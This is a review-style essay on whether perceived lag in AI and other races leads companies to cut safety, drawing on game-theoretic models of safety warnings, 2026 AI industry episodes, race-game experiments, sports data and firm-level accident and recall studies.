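Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to report on models before release. Anthropic announced such a plan in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic presented the plan as a way to inform the public, but rivals would read the same reports. Under Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, reports showing a close race could make that race more dangerous.

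### What a safety warning tells a competitor

A company that finds a dangerous ability in its own model may want to warn the people who can defend against it, but its competitors will read the warning too. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a danger and must decide whether to publish it. Its rival can't see how advanced the laboratory is. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the rival can infer from a warning that it may be behind.

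Suppose that 80% of laboratories with such a finding have passed an important milestone (q = 0.8). The rival speeds up its research only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the laboratory has passed the milestone (u = 0.5). Publishing is worth b = 1.4 to the laboratory, partly because defenders can then fix the problem. If the rival speeds up, a laboratory that has passed the milestone loses K_H = 2, and one that has not loses K_L = 1 because its lead is less valuable. Each laboratory's cost of preparing a warning is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 4.

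If the rival ignored every warning, 35% of both kinds of laboratory would publish. Then 80% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would want to speed up. If it reacted to every warning, advanced laboratories would lose more than they gained and would all stay silent. The remaining warnings would come from less advanced laboratories, which give the rival no reason to hurry. In equilibrium it therefore reacts to only some of them. Ding first calculates how much publishing would have to be worth for the rival to react every time:

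b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u) = 2 + 0.1/0.3 ≈ 2.33

The probability that it reacts to a given warning is then b/b†, or 1.4/2.33 = 0.6.

To check this, suppose 100 laboratories have a dangerous finding, and 80 of them are advanced. Before the cost of preparing the warning, an advanced laboratory gains 1.4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.2 from publishing. It publishes if the cost is below 0.2, which happens 5% of the time, so four of the 80 publish. A less advanced laboratory gains 1.4 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.8 and publishes 20% of the time, so four of the 20 publish. Half of the warnings therefore come from advanced laboratories. A rival that sees a warning believes there is a 50% chance that it came from an advanced laboratory, which makes the rival indifferent between speeding up and waiting. When the rival speeds up, there is a 50% chance that the laboratory it is responding to hasn't passed the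 milestone.

Now suppose a government rewards warnings, which raises the value of publishing from 1.4 to 1.75. Five laboratories of each kind publish, and the rival reacts 75% of the time, though its belief is still 50%. Someone who checked only whether the warnings were true and how advanced their senders were would see no change, even though each warning now does more to speed up the race.

Ding also shows that if a laboratory publishes only to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings reduce the total risk of an accident, even though they sometimes speed up the rival. Large outside rewards can reverse that result. Letting laboratories also warn defenders in confidence can make the rival react much less to each public warning. In Ding's numerical example, it cuts that reaction from 61% to 8%.

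### The Mythos warning

Ding's main example is Anthropic's announcement of 7 April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing, a programme to help defenders repair the affected systems. It also published a system card, a report on how it tested the model and what it found. The card described a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over Anthropic's previous frontier model. OpenAI could therefore read about Anthropic's progress directly, whereas the rival in Ding's model has to infer it from the warning.

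OpenAI widened access to its own cybersecurity programme, which had been running since February, a week later. Later in April its chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing" in a podcast interview. Ding cautions that it is impossible to tell from public records whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule, and one report suggests it may not have. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), published the day of the announcement, cites a source who said that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model and would release it only to a small set of companies. If the source was right, OpenAI had done most of the work before the warning and planned to be about as restrictive as Anthropic. Ding also argues that researchers shouldn't count wider access for defenders as racing.

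It isn't clear how far behind OpenAI was. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, called the model a step up over previous frontier models. By June, sceptics were pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Altman's remark doesn't settle what he believed in April. An executive who thought a rival was exaggerating would have made it, but so might one who was worried about being behind.

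### A rumour about mathematics

Ding's other episode is better evidence that news of a rival's progress can change what a company does, because OpenAI described its own reaction. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. It had started training a new internal model four days earlier, and the model's performance had already risen sharply. "Inspired by these rumors" and by that rise, OpenAI set the model to work on all the prize problems that were still open. On 5 September, after about 88 hours, a group of about 10,000 AI agents working at once solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time.

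The rumour led OpenAI to believe that Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had solved Navier–Stokes. OpenAI had already finished its own proof when it learned that they had only solved a related problem, a version of the Euler equations. It was therefore wrong to think it had lost on Navier–Stokes, though it was behind on the Euler problem. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that rumours of their method had reached OpenAI before the pair could publish. OpenAI denies that its researchers or its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release.

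The episode shows that OpenAI moved computing power and staff within hours of hearing that others might be ahead, but not that it cut its safety effort. OpenAI says it kept the monitoring and isolation it uses for all frontier model evaluations, although no outsider has confirmed this. The rumour may not have been decisive, since a company with a much stronger model would probably have tried it on famous problems soon anyway. Because the result was a mathematical proof rather than a product release, OpenAI had no launch date to meet and no public safety tests to shorten.

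### Guessing at a rival's computing power

Outsiders often judge AI companies by estimates of the computing power used to train their models, and these estimates can be wrong for a long time without anyone noticing. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models had typically been too high. He wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that "most" leaves open the possibility that the largest models used more.

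A competitor that trusted the public estimates would have credited too much of Claude's performance to computing power and too little to better methods, even if it was right that it was behind. Its managers might then have spent money on chips when they needed better research. There is no evidence that any company made this mistake, and competitors may have had better estimates than the public did.

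Kaplan also published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. He was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had released OpenAI's figures the month before and proposed using them to help pace AI development. Each company can now compare its progress with the other's on a measure that companies rarely share. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later training that teaches models to solve problems and write code, so two companies with similar loss could have finished models with very different abilities.

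## Experiments and sports contests: who takes risks when trailing

The race models assume that people change how much risk they take depending on their position. Researchers can test this on volunteers who play a race game for money, and on athletes, whose rank at each stage of a contest is recorded. In both settings, researchers can see a person's position and what they choose next, which is rarely possible with a company.

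### A race game with a safe and an unsafe move

The closest test so far is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published in July 2026. They recruited people online, matched them in pairs and told each to act for a company racing for "technological supremacy". Their main analysis covers 338 people. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved a player forward 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

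The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Players also earned a few points each round, and an Unsafe move always earned 1.4 points more than a Safe one, whatever the rival did. At the end, only a winner or a player who tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. Choosing Unsafe every time carried the maximum risk of a setback, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and choosing it half the time carried half that risk.

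The last rule gives a trailing player a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, each Unsafe move adds about 7 percentage points to the risk of a setback. A player who is sure to win has about 110 points to lose, so the added risk lowers that player's expected score by about 7 points, while the move earns only 1.4. A player who is sure to lose earns the same 1.4 points with no expected loss. Armstrong and colleagues made a similar assumption in their model, where only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. This assumption fits the car industry less well, because brakes can also fail on cars from the company in third place.

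### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting any data. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. The difference in risk should have mattered to them, because two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 27 points each at a maximum risk of 60% and only 7 at 90%. Two who always chose Safe could expect 59 each.

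The second prediction was that a player's general appetite for risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe. Before the race, each player had picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed payment to one with a large gap between the winning and losing amounts. That choice didn't predict how they raced.

After seeing these results, the researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10%. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This was significantly more than the other groups in a simple comparison, but not in the regressions, which adjust for age, sex and nationality. The groups also played in different months and differed in make-up, with South Africans forming 69% of the 10%-risk group and 23% of the 60%-risk group. It is therefore hard to be confident that the lower risk caused the extra Unsafe play.

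### The rival's last move

The other findings come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest pattern was that players copied each other, choosing Unsafe more often when their rival had just chosen it. The coefficient in the fullest regression is 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a player whose own last move was Safe and whose position was average, this means a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 83%. For example, a 50% chance of an Unsafe move would rise to about 65%.

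This result held in every version of the main regression. It was weaker (coefficient 0.282, p = 0.057) in the regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. Part of the larger coefficient in the main regression may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to choose Unsafe anyway.

An older experiment gives some evidence that risk-taking spreads when people can see it. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, ran tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10% of players did this in the early rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Players took less risk when the experimenters stopped showing them what the winners had chosen.

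Copying a rival is different from reacting to being behind. A company that sees a competitor release a model after two weeks of testing might shorten its own tests even if it is well ahead. An outsider who knew only that the company had cut testing during a race could easily conclude that it was afraid of losing.

### Does falling behind drive unsafe play?

The evidence on race position is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Position means how many steps a player is ahead of the rival, so a negative coefficient means that players who are further ahead choose Unsafe less. In the fullest regression, the coefficient is −0.296, with a p-value of 0.048, just below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Without the player's first-round choice in the regression, the coefficient is −0.238 and is not statistically significant (p = 0.113).

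Both figures apply only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. The regression also includes interaction terms, which let the effect of position depend on each player's previous move. The most important, +0.466 (p = 0.011), applies after a player's own Unsafe move. Adding it to −0.296 gives +0.170, so the effect changes direction. The table below shows the same sum for all four combinations of moves. The last column is reversed to show the effect of falling behind.

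| Previous round | Coefficient per step ahead | Change in odds of Unsafe per step behind |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.296 | +34% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | +8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | −16% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.205 | −19% |

Players who are behind seem to take more risk if they have been careful and less if they have just taken a risk, though the paper doesn't report whether the combined figures in the last three rows differ reliably from zero. Players chose Unsafe 58% of the time, so the bottom two rows describe more than half of all decisions. If the two players' moves were unrelated, both would have chosen Safe in about 17% of rounds. The true share is probably somewhat higher because rivals copied each other, but the result that the paper's title refers to comes from a minority of decisions.

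Two simpler regressions without the interactions estimate one average effect of position, at +0.106 and +0.065. Both estimates suggest that *leaders* choose Unsafe slightly more, but neither is significant at the usual level.

The title "Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development" therefore overstates the results, and one about copying a rival's unsafe moves would have fitted them better. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the analysis was exploratory and that readers shouldn't treat the associations as the effect of one round on the next.

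The experiment doesn't show that falling behind has no effect, either. A player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival, since every Unsafe move gains an extra half-step. The leaders are therefore mostly people who like to choose Unsafe, and they may keep doing so once ahead. This would partly hide any tendency among laggards to take more risk. The regressions that include the first-round choice partly correct for this, because players who opened with Unsafe did tend to choose it later. A better test would give randomly chosen players a head start.

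### Patent races in the laboratory

Experiments on patent races, in which players spend money to reach a discovery first, can show whether people who are behind keep trying or give up, but they don't offer a choice between safe and unsafe work. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested a model by Christopher Harris and John Vickers in which progress depends partly on luck and the leader invests more than the follower. In the laboratory, leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. Tied players invested more as they got closer to the finish, but the size of the gap mostly didn't have the effect the model predicted. Races also did not become one-player contests as the gap widened. Zizzo concluded that the results gave the model only limited support.

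A newer experiment, reported in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), did give some players a head start. In it, 94 people ran 470 races to a target of 16 points. Some pairs started level and others started two or four points apart. In each round a player could buy 0, 1 or 2 points, and each player gained an extra point if both bought any. Each player had turns starting ahead and starting behind, so a liking for risk or hard work could not explain who started in front.

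In theory, a player who is two or more points behind should stop spending at once, and the leader should then buy one point a round until the end. On average, followers bought 0.84 points a round in long races and 0.96 in short ones. Leaders bought about 1.5, and tied players bought the most, about 1.7. Followers did slacken, then, but many carried on in races they were very likely to lose, since players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. (The averages include followers who were only one point behind, for whom some spending makes sense.)

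Followers also spent less as they gained experience. In sessions that began with short races, their average spending fell from 0.97 points a round to 0.59 when they moved on to long races. In sessions that began with long races, it fell from 1.10 to 0.95 when they moved on to short ones. If managers learn the same way, those who have lost several races may drop out of the next one sooner than newcomers.

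The results of the two experiments differ most for close followers. Zizzo's followers kept up with the leader as long as the gap was small, while Kassab and Xie's spent clearly less on average. The rules may explain some of this difference, because luck plays a part in Zizzo's game and a player who is slightly behind can hope for a good draw. Neither result shows what a company that is behind would do with its safety budget.

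### Weightlifters take most risk in sixth place

Sports records can show whether risk-taking keeps rising as a competitor falls further behind, a question these experiments leave open. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, used records of 41,550 attempts by 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each athlete gets six attempts, three in each of two styles, and has to announce the weight before every one. A heavier lift scores higher if it succeeds but is more likely to fail. The announced weight therefore shows how much risk the athlete is taking, separately from how well the lift goes.

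Because stronger athletes usually both rank higher and lift more, Genakos and Pagliero compared the same athlete at different ranks within a single competition. They found that risk-taking rises from first place to sixth and then falls. An athlete in sixth place announces a weight at least 1.8 kg heavier than the same athlete would in first, which is about half the usual increase between attempts. Below seventeenth place, athletes take about as much risk as the leader. In simpler versions of the analysis, risk-taking also peaks at sixth place, but the difference from first place is between 0.65 and 0.89 kg.

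Risk therefore peaks in the upper part of the field, probably because medal winners get most of the money and attention. An athlete in twentieth place can't reach a medal by adding two kilograms. The gap between third and fourth place also fits this explanation. Athletes in fourth, just outside the medals, announce about 0.24 kg more than athletes in third, a bigger step than between any other neighbouring ranks except first and second. A medal works much like an aspiration level here, with athletes just below it taking extra risk.

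The weight athletes announced depended on how close their competitors were, as well as on rank. Most athletes had close competitors both ahead and behind. Compared with them, athletes with a close competitor only ahead announced 1.2 kg more, while those with one only behind announced 1.2 kg less, presumably to protect their place.

The effect is modest. An extra kilogram lowers the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so the extra 1.8 kg attempted in sixth place lowers it by about two. Pressure at the top had a larger effect. With the same weight on the bar, an athlete was at least 10% more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first, and tiredness did not explain the difference. Leaders chose lighter weights but lifted them worse, so counting only failed lifts could make it look as if leaders took more risks. Accident counts could mislead in the same way about companies,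 because a leader's engineers can make mistakes under pressure even if nobody decided to take a risk.

### Racing drivers and the threat from below

In motor racing, the threat of losing a place seems to encourage risk-taking more than the chance of gaining one. Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007), in *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, studied NASCAR's Winston Cup, then the top American stock-car championship, from 1990 to 2003. They measured how many competitors were close enough in the standings to overtake each driver (crowding from below) and how many the driver could hope to overtake (crowding from above). The estimated probability that a driver would crash in a race rose with crowding from below, while crowding from above had a smaller effect.

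These drivers were ahead of the people who threatened them, but they still fit the definition of perceived lag if they believed a rival was about to pass them. An incumbent that sees an entrant catching up is in much the same position. The study therefore supports a version of the popular claim in which the company that takes the risk is still ahead.

The crash result seems to conflict with the weightlifting result, where athletes were more careful when a competitor was close behind. This may be because a weightlifter can protect a place by choosing a weight that is easy to lift, but a driver can't protect one by slowing down. A company in a technology race is probably more like the driver, since another month of safety tests doesn't keep a rival behind it. The studies also measured different things. A crash is an outcome rather than a choice, so some of the extra crashes may have been mistakes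 made under pressure.

Bothner and colleagues found the strongest effect when the standings changed little from race to race. They attribute this to drivers paying more attention to the few competitors around them. The ranking of frontier AI companies can change within weeks, so if the NASCAR pattern applies to companies at all, it may fit older industries with stable rankings better than AI.

*Reacting to Status Threat?* found that in professional drag racing from 2009 to 2019, higher-ranked drivers reacted faster at the start when they faced the driver ranked just below them, while the lower-ranked drivers did not improve. A threat from below can evidently improve performance as well as cause crashes. In Formula 1, collisions between 1970 and 2014 were concentrated among drivers of similar standing, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Are You on a Collision Course with a Workplace Rival?*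 This fits the race models in which close contests are more dangerous.

Risk-taking may also depend on who the competitor is. *Going for it on fourth down* (2018) combined records from American football with a laboratory experiment and found that people took more risk against rivals than against other opponents. In the experiment, competing against a rival made people more physically aroused and more focused on what they could gain. This gives some support to the race models' assumption that enmity raises risk, though in those models the added risk comes from calculation rather than the emotional response found in the experiment.

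### From one player to a company

The AI race game may not apply to companies because its stakes were small. Players earned £2 for about 20 minutes and could add at most £5, and some may have chosen Unsafe because it was more fun. But the weightlifters were professionals competing for medals and sometimes for large cash rewards or a government job, and their position still affected how much risk they took.

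The people who took these risks also bore most of the consequences. A setback cost players their own earnings, and a failed lift used up one of the athlete's attempts. Only the racing drivers put others in serious danger. When a company skips a safety test, most of the harm can fall on its customers or on strangers, which gives it less reason to hold back than the players had. But regulators can fine a company and customers can leave it, which gives it a reason for caution that the players lacked. We can't tell from the experiment which of these differences matters more.

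Companies also seldom leave decisions to one person. A safety engineer, a lawyer or a board member can object to a rushed launch, although under threat rigidity such people may lose influence just when they are needed. Even in weightlifting, the decision isn't always the athlete's, since Genakos and Pagliero learned from interviews that coaches typically choose the weight. A World Economic Forum article (2017) applied their results to individual staff rather than whole companies. It suggested that managers could use promotions and bonuses to get cautious employees to experiment, but warned that competition for these rewards can also lead to excessive risk and worse average performance.

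The biggest limitation of these studies for understanding perceived lag is that everyone knew whether they were behind. The AI race game showed both players' progress on the screen after every round, and weightlifters can read the results on a board, so perceived and actual lag were nearly the same. None of these studies shows what people do when they wrongly believe they are behind. An experimenter could find out fairly easily by giving players delayed or unreliable reports of their rival's progress.

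The race game also let players catch up only by choosing Unsafe. They could not cut their prices, lobby for a rule that slowed the leader, buy the rival or look for a different race, so the game probably overstates how often a company that is behind would cut safety.

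## Statistical studies of firms: poor results, rivalry and safety

Researchers who study hundreds of firms at once rarely know whether the managers thought they were behind, so they use a figure from the accounts or the market instead. But their studies measure actual accidents, injuries and recalls, sometimes over decades.

These figures measure three different kinds of trouble. A firm can be short of money and unable to pay for work it would otherwise do, below its aspiration level (the performance it aims for), or technically behind, with a product that performs worse than a rival's. An airline that has earned a 2% margin for years and can't get a loan is short of money, though it may be meeting its own target. An airline whose margin drops from 12% to 8% has probably missed its target but may still have plenty of cash. A disk-drive maker with plenty of cash is technically behind if a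 rival's drives hold twice as much data. One kind of trouble can lead to another, since a firm with a worse product eventually loses sales, but a rich AI company could trail on capability for years before it ran short of money.

### Airlines with thin profits

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose measured financial trouble by the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. She measured safety mainly by the number of accidents, including any event that killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged an aircraft. She adjusted for the number and length of flights, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and the general improvement in safety over time.

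An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher had about 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, with a p-value of about 0.07.

Bad management could cause both low profits and accidents, so Rose also compared each airline's better and worse years. The estimated effect became larger and more precise. Permanent differences in management quality therefore can't explain it, but a temporary problem might, such as a messy merger that reduces profits and disrupts maintenance.

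The effect was strongest at the 15 smallest airlines and had no clear direction at the six largest, which included American, Delta and United. The accident data are too limited to show that the groups differed. Rose found a sharper contrast in reports of incidents, which are hazards short of an accident. Between 1981 and 1986, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but slightly more at large ones. Some of this may reflect how willing airlines were to report incidents.

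Rose suggests that the largest airlines could raise money more easily, or that regulators kept a closer watch on them. A rich AI company has similar access to money but may not face such close inspection.

### Debt, injuries and recalls

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, looked for the same effect across many industries. They matched injury records from US workplaces from 2002 to 2009 to the accounts of the 2,251 firms that owned them. When a firm's debt was one standard deviation higher relative to its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries per hour worked the following year. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5%.

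Debt is an indirect measure of being short of money, because firms choose how much to borrow. Cash is a more direct measure, but the evidence for it was weaker. Firms with more cash had fewer injuries, though the link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared the same workplace in different years.

They therefore turned to three events that changed how much cash some firms had, for reasons unrelated to safety:

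- In 2004 a tax law let US firms bring foreign profits home at a rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- In 2008 firms whose debts happened to fall due had to repay them while credit was scarce.
- Rising oil prices gave oil companies more to spend at their other businesses.

Injuries fell when companies received more money and rose when they received less. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that one standard deviation of extra cash flow reduces injuries by 8% to 12%. But the individual tests have weaknesses. In the 2008 test, the two groups of workplaces already had different injury trends before the crisis. The oil test covered only 19 oil companies. The tax test had the best-matched groups, but when Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces within the same industry, its effect was statistically significant in only one of their two models. The case for a real effect is that the results were in the same direction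 for three unrelated events.

In contrast, an older study by Filer and Golbe (2003) found that firms with more debt had fewer violations of workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw note that its sample was small and that a firm can cut safety spending in ways that injure people without breaking a rule.

Customers may be at risk too. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that firms with more debt, or closer to financial distress, were more likely to recall products, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. They also studied two events that reduced cash flow across whole industries. However, each recall reflects both a defect and a decision to admit it. The true effect on defects is larger than the effect on recalls if firms in trouble put off expensive recalls, and smaller if regulators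 pay more attention to such firms.

Pressure can also come from outside the firm. Lenders often attach conditions to a loan, such as a limit on total debt, and gain power over a borrower that breaks them. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplaces became more dangerous after such breaches and attributes this to the lenders' demands for lower costs. Investors could put similar pressure on an AI company that still had billions in the bank by threatening to withhold the next round of funding.

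Doing well can also lead firms to make unsafe products. In *Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry*, Shah, Ball and Netessine used seven years of data on car plants and identified heavy use of a plant's capacity as one cause of later recalls. Plants usually run near capacity when their cars are selling well, so a study of only struggling carmakers would miss this risk.

### Close to the target

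Madsen studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and compared their profits with a target based on their recent results. According to Brigham Young University (BYU), accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its target. The chance of an accident was 7% lower for every 10% that its results differed from the target, in either direction. If missing a target makes managers take risks, accidents might be expected to rise steadily as results get worse, but neither this study nor a second one found that pattern.

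Caskey and Ozel (2017) found something similar for workplace injuries, using stock analysts' profit forecasts as the target. According to a summary on the public health blog The Pump Handle, firms that just met or slightly beat the forecast had higher injury rates than firms that beat it comfortably or missed it completely.

A plausible reason is that a small cut only helps a manager who is close to the target. Postponing some training might turn a narrow miss into a narrow success, but it won't make up for a very bad year. The same reasoning could explain why weightlifters just outside the medals took more risk than those far below them. It also means that the firms near the target are not a random group. Some may be there because they cut safety spending, while similar firms that kept up their spending missed the forecast.

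Rose's finding that less profitable airlines had more accidents doesn't necessarily conflict with Madsen's, because she measured how profitable an airline was and he measured how far it was from its usual results. An airline with a thin but steady margin counts as less profitable in her study but as close to its usual results in his.

Gaba and Greve studied what airlines do when they are failing on both safety and profit. The two goals conflict, at least in the short run, because replacing an aircraft model with a poor safety record is expensive. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* phrases the managers' question as "how safe can we afford to be?" Even so, airlines with low profits changed their fleets more after accidents than highly profitable ones did, according to INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable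 ones*. They sold models that people saw as less safe because they were worried about survival.

This is the best evidence in this group that poor results can make a company more careful, but it has weaknesses. Airlines in financial trouble often sell aircraft to raise cash, regardless of safety. A change of fleet is also a safety measure, not proof of fewer accidents. Passengers can see that change, and a struggling airline might sell a notorious aircraft while still spending less on maintenance. In that case, Rose's findings and those of Gaba and Greve would both be right.

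### Do firms respond to a rival's progress?

None of these studies measures whether a firm's technology is behind a rival's. Innovation economists have measured this, but to study new products rather than safety.

The disk-drive industry is useful for studying technology races because a single number, the amount of data that fits on a given area of disk, shows who is ahead. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms trailing the leader were more likely to innovate. He adjusted for how easily firms could raise money, which helps separate the effect of being technically behind from the effect of being poor. The pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own computers and at times when many firms were entering the market. Rivals' moves probably matter less in those situations, so the weaker pattern supports the idea that the firms were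 racing.

But trailing firms may innovate more because they have less to lose. A new drive takes sales from the old one, which most hurts the firm that sells the most old drives. Igami (2013) modelled disk-drive makers between 1981 and 1998 and estimated that this effect explains at least 51% of incumbents' delay in innovating relative to entrants. Incumbents were slow even though they had lower costs and a strong motive to innovate first. Igami compared incumbents with entrants rather than leaders with laggards, so his result offers another explanation for Lerner's pattern but doesn't rule out a race. It also suggests that an incumbent may choose to fall behind to protect sales of its existing products.

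Catching up may be possible only at certain times. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry*, which also uses disk-drive data, finds that leaders tend to stay ahead once a generation of products is mature. A forum post, *Is AI like disk drives?*, asks whether the rewards for innovation in AI would produce the pattern Lerner found. Even if they did, a trailing firm might innovate more and still test its products thoroughly.

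Drug companies seem to pay much less attention to each other. Cockburn and Henderson's *Racing to Invest?* (1994) used confidential records from ten large firms, five American and five European, that together did about a quarter of the world's drug research. The records covered 20 years and showed spending on individual programmes, such as research on one type of blood-pressure drug. If the firms were racing, a rise in one firm's spending should have led its rivals to spend more.

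Firms might all increase spending at once because of a scientific breakthrough. Cockburn and Henderson adjusted for this by tracking the 100 most cited papers in the life sciences each year, as Cockburn explains in a chapter of OHE's *Risk and Return* (1999). After the adjustment, spending was only weakly related across firms. A firm's spending on a programme the year before was almost the only thing that predicted its current spending on that programme.

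They also found that a company whose competitors were 10% more productive than average was about 2% more productive itself, presumably because it could learn from their discoveries. If the companies had been racing for a single prize, a rival's success should have left the others less to discover.

Cockburn cautions that if one firm has a big enough head start, the others may give up, and then firms' spending wouldn't move together even though every firm was watching its rivals. The study also covers only the discovery of new drugs, not the later stages when firms test them on people, so it can't show whether a competitor's progress shortens those tests.

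### Rushed protein structures

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied scientists rather than companies, but they come closest to measuring how competition affects careful work. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, and the first team to publish gets most of the credit. The database also records measures of each structure's quality, such as the sharpness of the X-ray data and how well the model fits data that the team set aside. Hill and Stein combined three of these measures into one quality score for 20,434 newly solved structures.

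They couldn't observe how much competition each team expected, so they estimated how attractive each project looked beforehand. They predicted how often other scientists would cite the result, using facts known in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They call this prediction the project's potential. A project with high potential should attract more teams, and its researchers should know that.

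To check this, they counted how often a second team had already deposited its own version of a structure when the first team's became public. This happened for about 6% of low-potential structures (10th percentile) and about 10% of high-potential ones (90th percentile). The count misses teams that gave up earlier.

The next table converts their estimates into the difference between a high-potential and a low-potential structure. Teams took about 21 months on average to deposit a structure after collecting their X-ray data.

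| Comparison | Time saved | Loss of quality, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| All projects | 2.4 months | 0.67 |
| Adjusted for the protein's size | 2.3 months | 0.61 |
| Projects by the same lead scientist | 1.5 months | 0.49 |
| Same lead scientist, adjusted for size | 1.3 months | 0.45 |

The loss of quality is clear in every row, but the time saved is statistically significant only in the first two. The evidence that the same scientist hurries more on a promising project is therefore weaker than the evidence that the work is worse. The dates also exclude the months a team spends growing protein crystals, when much of the rushing could happen.

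Quality might fall with potential because important proteins are harder to solve. Hill and Stein tested this by comparing structures from publicly funded groups whose job is to map many different proteins with structures from other scientists. The publicly funded groups publish only about 20% of their structures in journals, while other scientists publish more than 80%. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should fall as steeply with potential for both, but it fell less for the publicly funded groups.

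They also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields and randomly varied how much competition a project seemed to face. Researchers who believed a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Because the level of competition was random, this is unusually direct evidence that a *belief* about rivals can reduce careful work, whether or not the rivals exist. However, people don't always do what they say they would in a survey. The experiment also tested the effect of believing that rivals are close, which a leader can believe as easily as a laggard.

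The penalty for losing these races is fairly small. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams who lost were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although their work got less attention. Researchers therefore seem to rush even when second place is worth a good deal. Later teams usually fixed rushed work by solving the protein again, at about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion. When a company releases an unsafe product, redoing the work can't always undo the harm.

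### A rich AI company that trails

The studies of debt and cash apply least well to a rich AI company with a weaker model. It can afford to keep its safety staff, and the largest airlines in Rose's data showed no clear link between profits and accidents. But even with money, it may be short of time and computing power. If all its computing power is in use, more safety testing means less training until new data centres open. Smaller AI companies that depend on outside funding may be more like Cohn and Wardlaw's indebted firms.

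A rival's benchmark score can serve as an aspiration level, so the studies of missed targets fit AI companies better. Madsen's pattern would then imply that risk is greatest at companies slightly behind or slightly ahead, which is where the short leads on Epoch's index place the top companies most of the time. But the target in those studies was profit, which a company can raise directly by cutting its safety budget, whereas skipping safety tests doesn't directly raise a model's benchmark score. Skipping tests mainly brings the release date forward, so it should tempt managers more when they are racing to launch first than when their model is simply worse.

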